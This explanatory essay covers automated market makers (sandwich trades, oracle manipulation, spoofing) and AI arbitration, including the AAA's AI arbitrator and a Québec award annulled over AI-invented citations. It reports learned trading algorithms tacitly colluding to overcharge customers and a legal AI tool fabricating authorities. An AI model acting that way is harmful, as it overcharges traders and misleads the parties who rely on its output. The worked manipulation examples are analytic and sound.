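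One remedy is to give prices less time to go stale. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. Fritsch and Canidio estimate that adding one every tenth of a second would reduce arbitrage losses by 20% to 70%, depending on the currencies. Other designs let prices go stale but return some of the arbitrage profit to depositors. In one such design, firms bid for the right to manage a pool and set its fees. *am-AMM* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, this attracts more deposits than any fixed fee up to the design's cap. But it also means the manager can change the fee traders pay.

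### Sandwich trades

The constant-product rule treats everyone alike, but each trade changes the price for the next one, so a trader's place in the queue matters. Suppose Ben sends $10,000 to the original pool of 100 ether and $200,000. If nobody trades before him, he gets 4.76 ether. Someone who sees his order coming can buy $20,000 of ether first, which raises the price, so Ben gets only 3.95. The attacker then sells the ether back for about $21,770, a profit of $1,770 before fees. Traders call this a sandwich. Ben can protect himself by setting a minimum amount of ether to accept, but if he sets it too high, an ordinary price change may make his order fail.

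*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes an attack in May 2025 on a trader who spent 0.83 ether on an obscure token. He received about 6% less of the token than he otherwise would have, and the attacker made about $128.

Whoever puts the transactions in order can carry out such an attack or sell the opportunity to someone else. Many traders now send their orders privately to avoid this. According to Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (*No Place to Hide*, 2026), the share of Ethereum trades visible to the public beforehand fell from 60% in mid-2023 to under 20% in mid-2026. Over those three years they counted 1.79 million sandwich attacks on public Ethereum trades and 30,607 on private ones. The daily number of attacks on public trades fell sharply over the period.

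Solana, another large blockchain, has no public queue, yet Heimbach and colleagues found 28.0 million sandwich attacks there. The attackers made $383 million before fees, or about $14 per attack. In the first half of the period, a subset of the computers that take turns assembling blocks was involved in a disproportionate share of the attacks. From 2025 the victims were concentrated among users of particular apps, which suggests the leak had moved to those apps.

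A neutral-sounding rule for ordering trades doesn't necessarily fix this. The Tron blockchain processes transactions in order of arrival, yet the researchers found 38,567 sandwich attacks there, apparently by bots that saw an order and raced to get ahead of it. They found none on two other blockchains, Arbitrum and Monad, but caution that this shows only what attackers have done so far. Batching orders is more promising because it removes the advantage of going first.

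### Price-feed attacks

Other programs often read a pool's price and act on it, which gives people a reason to manipulate that price. Suppose a lending program values ether at the price in the original pool and lends up to half the value of a borrower's ether. Ben deposits 1,000 ether worth $2 million. He then spends $200,000 to buy 50 ether from the pool, which raises the pool's price from $2,000 to $8,000. The program now values his deposit at $8 million and lends him $4 million, which he never repays. He loses his $2 million deposit and has overpaid by $100,000 for the other 50 ether, so he gains $1.9 million.

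*Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (2026) defines the cost of manipulation as the least an attacker must lose to move the reported price by a given factor. In a constant-product pool holding y dollars, raising the price by a factor of r costs y(√r + 1/√r − 2) before fees. This is the $100,000 in Ben's case. If Ben can sell the 50 ether back before anyone else trades, he loses only the fees.

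*From Means to Medians* (2025) describes a real attack on the trading platform Mango Markets, in which a trader used $10 million to inflate the price of a token. It also cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that 41 price-feed attacks in 2022 cost such platforms $403.2 million. The pool's rule can work perfectly during such an attack. The lender's mistake is treating one small market's latest price as the value of ether. If the lender used the median price from several large markets, Ben would have to move the price in more than half of them.

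### Do learned market makers overcharge?

A market maker that learns from experience can widen its spread when informed traders are active. But several such market makers may learn to keep their spreads wide even when they don't need to.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) tested market-making algorithms that use a simple method called Q-learning. Each algorithm keeps an estimate of the profit from each price it could charge, usually picks the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. The algorithms learned to cope with informed traders but charged more than the competitive price. The markup was larger when their feedback was noisier. It also grew when adverse selection became less costly, the opposite of what standard theory predicts.

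If a share is worth either $90 or $110, as in the earlier example, a market maker that sells at $102 breaks even on average but loses $8 or gains $12 on each sale. At $103 it would average a $1 profit, with swings just as large. Even after 100 sales at one price, its average profit would typically still be about $1 away from the true average. Because of this noise, an algorithm that has a few unlucky sales at the competitive price may rarely try that price again, which gives its rival less reason to charge it.

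In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong trained competing market makers with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, and the market makers' spreads also settled above the competitive level. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) found that Q-learning algorithms could learn to cooperate without communicating when the payoffs favoured it. In 1994, researchers reported a similar pattern among human dealers, who avoided prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. That kept their spreads at $0.25 or more.

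In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied learning algorithms that acted as informed traders rather than market makers. Informed traders earn more as a group if they trade cautiously and don't reveal what they know, and the algorithms learned to do this without any agreement or communication. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises the two ways this happened. In one, the algorithms punished any that traded too aggressively, which worked only when prices were not too efficient. In the other, they all learned the same excessive caution, which persisted even in efficient markets.

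Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues say did not exist. He has a point about the word, and it matters for enforcement, because a regulator who searches the firms' messages for a conspiracy won't find one. But customers pay too much with or without an agreement, and to detect that, a regulator would have to compare the market makers' spreads with their actual costs.

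It is less clear how common this is outside the laboratory. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments on algorithmic collusion use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is a particularly important or widespread way to set prices. In one study, the algorithms stopped colluding if they experimented often enough, and in another, collusion broke down when they moved from their training environment to the market. Most experiments on financial markets also involve fewer than ten algorithms, and an earlier version of the paper by Colliard and colleagues found that the markup shrinks as more market makers compete. Operators should test for the problem before using a learned market maker, but the experiments are weak evidence that real spreads are already too wide.

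Like AI judges, trading agents that run the same model may make the same errors, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns, so competition between them may help less.

### Misleading orders

A market maker that sets prices using more than completed trades is also easier to deceive. On most stock exchanges, traders can see one another's unfilled orders, and many algorithms use these to predict the next price change. Spoofing exploits these predictions. Suppose Ben wants to sell. He places large buy orders that he intends to cancel, the algorithms respond to the apparent demand by raising their prices, and he sells to them.

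*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated 1,160 days of trading to measure the effect of spoofing. The market had 500 agents that traded more or less at random, 500 that traded on their own estimates of value, and 10 that predicted prices from unfilled orders. Spoofing was profitable and hurt the agents that used unfilled orders. The harm increased with the size of the fake orders, up to a limit. Those ten agents represented high-frequency traders, so the result is only indirect evidence about learned market makers, but a learned market maker that relied on unfilled orders would have the same weakness. The study's eventual aim was to train a trading algorithm not to spoof, since one rewarded only for profit might learn to spoof by itself.

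This tactic doesn't work on a constant-product pool, because only trades change its price. Ben would have to trade with real money to move it, and an arbitrageur could take some of that money from him.

### When an operator sets the price

Since 2024, some blockchain market makers have stopped using a fixed price curve. Instead, a single firm supplies the money and keeps sending new prices to a program on the blockchain. These proprietary market makers accounted for more than half of the trading between Solana's currency and USDC by 2026. Outsiders can see each trade but not how the firm chooses its prices, so they can't tell whether a person, a formula or a learned model sets them.

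*Active Liquidity On Chain* (Solmaz, Heimbach and Milionis, 2026) compared proprietary market makers with fixed-rule pools over the year to August 2026. Two seconds after a trade on Solana, the market makers were ahead by 37 cents per $10,000 on average, while the pools were behind by 22 cents. On Base, another blockchain, the market makers were ahead by $1.19 and the pools were behind by 62 cents. The main reason is that a price update costs far less than a trade, so a market maker can usually change its price before an arbitrageur trades at the old one.

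Ordinary traders seem to benefit too. Solmaz and colleagues looked at trades made while the outside price was barely moving, because these probably came from people with no special information. On Solana, these traders paid $0.26 per $10,000 to the proprietary market makers and $2.59 to the pools. On Base the difference was small, with traders paying $1.26 to the market makers and $1.38 to the pools. The fixed rule therefore costs both traders and depositors money, because a pool that can't avoid informed traders has to charge everyone else more.

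But the proprietary market makers don't treat everyone alike. The researchers decoded the program of Tessera, the largest on Base, and found that it sorts traders by their blockchain addresses. Those on an approved list paid 78 cents per $10,000, those on a penalty list paid $4.96, and a third group could not trade. This may be a sensible defence if the penalised addresses belong to arbitrageurs. But neutrality is meant to rule out such sorting, unless a published rule defines which behaviour puts an address on each list.

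Tessera's quotes were also better than the prices people got. Trading apps compare market makers using the prices at the end of one block, but the trade happens in the next. Tessera tended to lower a fee near the end of each block and raise it early in the next one. Only 39% of trades went through at the quoted price, and the average trade was $1.08 per $10,000 worse than quoted. A trader who gets a worse price can't easily tell whether the market moved or the operator worsened the price on purpose, just as a winning bidder can't tell whether a rival bid was real.

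A fixed rule makes more sense when strangers' deposits are at stake, because the depositors can check the code and know that no manager will change it. When the operator risks only its own money, traders can accept a secret pricing method as long as they see the real price before they commit, because they can turn down the trade. Solmaz and colleagues suggest a program that collects every market maker's price within the trade itself and picks the best. Ana could then be sure of getting the best price available to her, though she still wouldn't know whether Ben was getting a better one.

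## Reasons, appeal and authority in automated dispute resolution

A tenant in a deposit dispute may want more from a referee than a trader wants from a market, because the trader can refuse a market maker's price but a tenant who loses is stuck with the decision.

Suppose an arbitration company uses a frozen model to decide Ana's dispute with Ben. The model passes every swap test, and tenants' lawyers can usually predict its decisions. A cryptographic proof shows that the company ran the promised program once, and both parties checked and signed the case file. The company meets all four requirements, but the decision it sends Ana is only one line, "Ben keeps $800."

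Ana may want to know why. She may suspect that the model misread the date on a cleaning invoice, and want somebody to correct the mistake. If she never agreed to use this company, she may also ask what right it has to decide. The four requirements don't resolve these concerns, because they mostly describe how a system behaves across many cases. A model that misreads one invoice in fifty, regardless of which side the mistake hurts, can be neutral and predictable and still misread hers.

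A referee can give reasons, allow appeals or have authority without the other two. Two neighbours who agree to settle a dispute over a hedge by tossing a coin give the toss authority, although they get no reasons and can't appeal. A newspaper columnist can explain very well why one party to a dispute should have won, but can't order the other to pay.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit founded in 1926, has administered more than eight million disputes. In November 2025 it opened an AI arbitrator for construction cases with two parties and no live witnesses (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Law360 (2025) reports that the AAA trained the arbitrator on about 1,400 past cases and refined it with examples that experts had labelled.

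The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the current procedure. Both sides must agree to use the AI, and the claimant pays $2,500, which includes the human arbitrator's fee. Each side files its arguments and evidence. The AI summarises them, and the parties check the summaries and comment. The AI also picks a human arbitrator from the association's list and drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

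The parties can therefore correct the AI's understanding of what they said, but not its reasoning. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page says that the parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If the AI summarises a builder's claim correctly but then applies the wrong clause of the contract, only the human arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award binds the builder. Afterwards, the builder has ten business days to report clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator can't reconsider anything else.

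It is also slightly unclear who decides. The web page says that the AI does not make case decisions on its own, but the rules have the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". The first version of that clause, in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), described the human as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the AI's decision. The association added "revising as needed" in 2026, which at least makes clear that the arbitrator can disagree.

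### Savings without cases

The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI arbitrator delivers decisions 20% to 25% faster and 35% to 45% cheaper. Its web page attributes similar figures to "early results", but its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* had already given the advertised figures in October 2025, before the service opened, and attributed them to "early testing". The law firm Gowling WLG reported wider ranges from the association, with savings of 20% to 35% in time and 30% to 50% in cost.

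Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI arbitrator had produced no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The figures therefore began as projections. They may since have come true, but the association's page doesn't give the number of cases behind them, and real cases would be unlikely to produce exactly the same percentages.

The timetable alone makes a modest saving of time plausible. The respondent has ten business days to answer the claim. The claimant's case, the respondent's case and the claimant's reply can then take ten business days each. A faster arbitrator can't shorten the time spent waiting for the parties, which can total eight weeks.

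The association has nevertheless expanded the service to commercial disputes. Dechert, another law firm, reported in the spring that a companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, would be released in June. It uses the same AI reasoning to predict a result from one party's submission. This should help parties foresee decisions, but it also lets them practise their submissions, as they could with a copy of a prediction market's judge. The danger is smaller than in a prediction market, because in a real case the other side replies and a person reads the draft.

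### Does the arbitrator really review the draft?

The losing party can't tell from a signature whether the arbitrator spent six hours on the documents or ten minutes on the AI's draft. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. Arbitrators could gradually stop reasoning for themselves and only check what the AI has written. This would matter even if the drafts were accurate, because models have tended to apply rules more rigidly than people do, and the arbitrator is the one who can notice when a case needs a more flexible approach.

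Careful review also takes time, which the AI is supposed to save. In a comment on the website of ACRGNY, a group for dispute-resolution professionals, Richard Ziegler argued that the AI might save little money because arbitrators would have to review its output so thoroughly. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* raises the same problem.

The advertised savings are small enough that an arbitrator could still have time to review the case properly. Suppose a case normally takes an arbitrator ten hours and that time is the only cost. A 35% saving leaves six and a half hours, enough to read the file of a small construction dispute. A 90% saving would leave one hour, and we could no longer assume that the arbitrator had read the evidence.

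The association could measure the drafts' influence with an experiment on closed cases that either side might reasonably have won. For each case it would prepare two drafts, one in favor of each side, and give each arbitrator one of them at random. If the draft had no influence, claimants would win equally often with either. If arbitrators signed whatever they received, claimants would always win with one draft and never with the other. Win rates of 75% and 25% would mean the draft had decided half the cases. This experiment could tell the association more than counting how often arbitrators change the drafts, because one arbitrator might move commas in every draft while another might check each one carefully and find nothing wrong.

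The American Arbitration Association should repeat such a test every year. Its *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. This may be because people who already trusted AI were the first to use it. But if experience creates the trust, arbitrators will review the first AI drafts they receive more carefully than the hundredth.

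A losing party can't investigate this alone, because the association's rules forbid the parties to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses. Such rules are common and protect arbitrators from harassment by losing parties, but here they also hide how the arbitrator used the draft. The association could give both sides the draft along with the final award, so they could at least see what the arbitrator changed.

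### Invented authorities in Québec

In April 2026 a Québec court set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied on sources that an AI had made up. The case, *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, began when an association of care homes claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority on behalf of one of its members. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the association had missed a 90-day deadline in its contract.

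According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, the court found that the arbitrator had cited five sources that did not exist: a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* reports that these were the only authorities behind his own legal analysis, and that his other citations repeated those of the parties. The judge concluded that the arbitrator had probably handed part of his decision to AI, and that the invented sources were enough evidence of this without an expert.

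The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, told a trade publication that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check. If so, the AI did not decide the case, but the award gave the parties reasons that had played no part in persuading him, which is also a failure to give reasons.

The court allowed arbitrators to use AI but forbade them from delegating the decision to it, because the parties had chosen a particular person to decide. The court compared AI to a law clerk, who may help as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasoning. It also declined to say that every false citation should undo an award. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* suggests that this award could have survived if the arbitrator had verified the sources or if the false ones had been minor.

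The care homes got a new arbitrator but no ruling on whether they were right about the deadline. They had also argued that the 90-day limit was illegal because the law gave them three years. The court refused to consider whether the arbitrator had made a legal error, since a request to annul an award is not an appeal. For the same reason, an award based on a misreading of real cases would probably have stood.

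The false citations also made this case unusually easy to detect. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could recognise too much reliance on AI when there are no such obvious mistakes. As models invent fewer sources, an arbitrator who signs an AI's work without reading it will leave less evidence.

John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to throw out an arbitration award in favour of Valve, which runs the video-game store Steam, alleging that the arbitrator had used AI to write it. The court decided the case on jurisdictional grounds and did not rule on the allegation.

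### Consent as a source of authority

The Québec arbitrator lacked authority to delegate because the parties had agreed that he would decide. In the AAA's procedure, the parties agree beforehand to an AI draft. Arbitration Matters points out that parties can entrust some or all of a decision to AI, and that the loser would then have very little room to challenge the award.

The loser could still object if the arbitrator didn't do what the parties had agreed to. Suppose a builder accepts an AI draft on the understanding that a person will review it, and the person signs it unread. The builder could argue that the association had not followed the agreed procedure. As Wolters Kluwer explains, the Québec court acted on a similar ground, and the main treaty on enforcing awards abroad contains one too. But the builder would find it hard to prove that the person hadn't read the draft.

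The effect of consent also varies by country. Mayer Brown notes that under French law only a natural person can act as an arbitrator. An award that an AI had really decided might therefore fail in France even if both parties had consented to this.

How freely people consent matters too. Two construction companies with lawyers can weigh a cheaper process against its risks, and under the AAA's rules either can refuse the AI and choose ordinary arbitration. If Ben's company instead writes the AI into every lease, Ana can only sign or look for another flat. Gorer fears a two-tier system in which large disputes get human deliberation and small ones get AI. People with small claims might still prefer AI to no hearing, since many can't afford ordinary arbitration. But that is a reason to offer them the choice after a dispute arises, when they know what they are giving up.

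### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps a court research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The same applies to similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which, according to Mondaq, includes arbitration. Tools for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, are outside the category. Under the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but people must make the final decision.

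The Act allows high-risk systems but gives their suppliers and users extra duties, including managing risks, keeping logs and arranging human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to override it and must be made aware of automation bias. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision can also ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

Those duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Once they apply, a party like Ana should find it easier to get reasons, but the Act gives her no new appeal against the award. An operator could also train its reviewers about automation bias without measuring how many errors they miss.

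### What a low appeal rate means

Software has helped settle disputes for decades. Colin Rule, who ran eBay's dispute resolution system in the 2000s, has said that it handled about 60 million disputes a year, roughly 90% of them without staff involvement. The software mostly helped buyers and sellers reach a settlement. When they couldn't, eBay decided, and it could enforce its decision because it controlled the accounts and often the payments.

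British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016, handles thousands of disputes a year. These include small claims up to C$5,000 and disputes between owners in shared buildings. Software guides people through the process and encourages them to settle, but human members decide the remaining cases and publish their reasons. The tribunal's authority comes from a statute rather than from terms of service. The losing party can ask the province's Supreme Court to review a decision, but few do.

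Low appeal rates, which operators like to cite as evidence that people accept their decisions, may only reflect that appeals cost more than the claims are worth. Suppose the tribunal wrongly orders Ana to pay C$800, and a lawyer would charge C$3,000 to take the case to court. She won't appeal, however sure she is that she was right. In a system where every claim is small and every appeal is expensive, the appeal rate would be close to zero even if a third of the decisions were wrong.

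An operator that wants to know its error rate has to look for errors itself. It could pick 200 decisions at random each year and have experienced people decide them again without seeing the first result. If they reach a different result in 20, about 10% of all decisions are either wrong or so close that they could have gone the other way.

### A machine that hears the appeal

In baseball's 2026 system, a human umpire makes the call first, and the machine is used only if a player appeals. Each team starts a game with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. Players have to challenge a call at once, without help from the bench.

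Players averaged just over four challenges a game in the first season, and those challenges reversed about 5,700 calls. An umpire calls roughly 150 pitches a game, so players challenged about 3% of the calls. They mostly challenge calls they think are mistakes, so their 54% success rate doesn't measure how often umpires are wrong overall.

Letting the parties choose what to review narrows the search for errors. The AAA's arbitrator has to check the whole draft, while the computer in baseball reviews only the few calls that somebody with a close view believes are wrong. A failed challenge counts against the team's limit, which discourages players from contesting everything. Correction takes seconds, and an animation on the scoreboard shows the whole stadium where the ball went. For a question about the position of a ball, the animation is as good as an argument.

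The system also has a clear source of authority. A committee of owners, players and an umpire approved it in 2025, before anyone knew which calls it would reverse.

A computer can settle whether a pitch crossed a line, but most disputes involve questions that can't be settled by measurement, such as whether a builder's delay was reasonable. On those questions, a second opinion from a machine would often be only another opinion. Arbitration could still allow a limited number of challenges, as baseball does. The American Arbitration Association could show both sides the draft award and let each make two objections, which the arbitrator would have to answer in writing. It could charge for each objection and refund the fee if the objection succeeds. This would add perhaps a week and direct the arbitrator's attention to the passages most likely to be wrong.

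### AI mediators

A mediator needs less authority than an arbitrator because it only helps people agree. Either side can walk away, so neither needs a way to appeal a bad suggestion.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI mediators with untrained human mediators in 164 role-played disputes. A buyer believed a seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller refused a refund, and each had posted a bad review of the other. A person played the seller, and GPT-4o played the buyer. GPT-5 mediated some disputes, people hired online mediated others, and the rest had no mediator.

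The parties failed to agree in 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54% of those with no mediator and 58% of those with a human mediator. These differences could be due to chance. Sellers' negative emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell on average from 0.24 before the AI's messages to 0.18 afterwards, while human mediators had no clear effect. The AI suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, and human mediators did so at 7% of theirs. There was weak evidence that the AI helped the two sides find more valuable deals when they cared about different things.

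The human mediators were novices, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can match a professional. Another AI model rated the emotions, but it agreed only moderately with people's ratings of anger and hardly at all with their ratings of fear. The mediators could also see how much each side valued a refund, an apology and the reviews. In a real dispute, a seller who knew the mediator would use this information might exaggerate how much a refund would hurt, just as Ana could gain by understating her value for a painting.

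Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, used LLM agents in place of all the people and ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 Chinese civil disputes. This is a cheap way to compare mediation methods before trying them on people. It can't show whether people would keep to the settlements, because the simulated parties had no money at stake.

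Parties are also less free to walk away if the mediator can influence what happens next. If an arbitration company's AI mediates a dispute and the same model will draft the award, a party may treat the model's suggestion as a preview of the decision. That would give the mediator some of a judge's power without the duty to give reasons. The company should use separate systems for mediation and arbitration, and keep what the parties say in mediation out of the arbitration file.

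### One model for many venues

*The Verge* has reported that the AAA's system runs on OpenAI's models, according to an extract in Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*. Other arbitration companies, tribunals and online shops may well choose the same supplier. Even if each had its own rules and human reviewers, they could all make the same mistake about the same clause.

Appeals would then correct fewer errors. Suppose a model decides 100 disputes and gets 10 wrong, and the 10 people wronged appeal to a second, equally accurate model. If the two models erred independently, the second would correct 9 of the 10 errors. If their errors had the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured between leading models, it would correct only about 4. An appeal to the same model with the same file would correct almost none, unless the model's answers varied by chance.

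Relying on one model also weakens consent. If Ana distrusts one company's arbitrator, she can ask Ben to agree to another, but this is little help if both companies send the file to the same model. A supplier's update could change results at once in every venue that uses the model. Gorer adds that a system trained on past awards may amplify any bias in them, and outsiders can't easily check because the awards are often confidential. If later versions are trained on awards that the AI drafted, patterns in its early awards could become standard practice across an industry.

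When tribunals share a model, a fault found at one can be fixed at all of them, parties can learn one system instead of ten, and small tribunals get a model they couldn't afford to build. An operator can keep most of these benefits and still send appeals to a person who hasn't seen the model's draft. It could also have people decide a random 5% of all cases without AI. Those cases would cost more, but they would give the operator a baseline to compare the model with and keep some arbitrators in practice at deciding cases from the documents.
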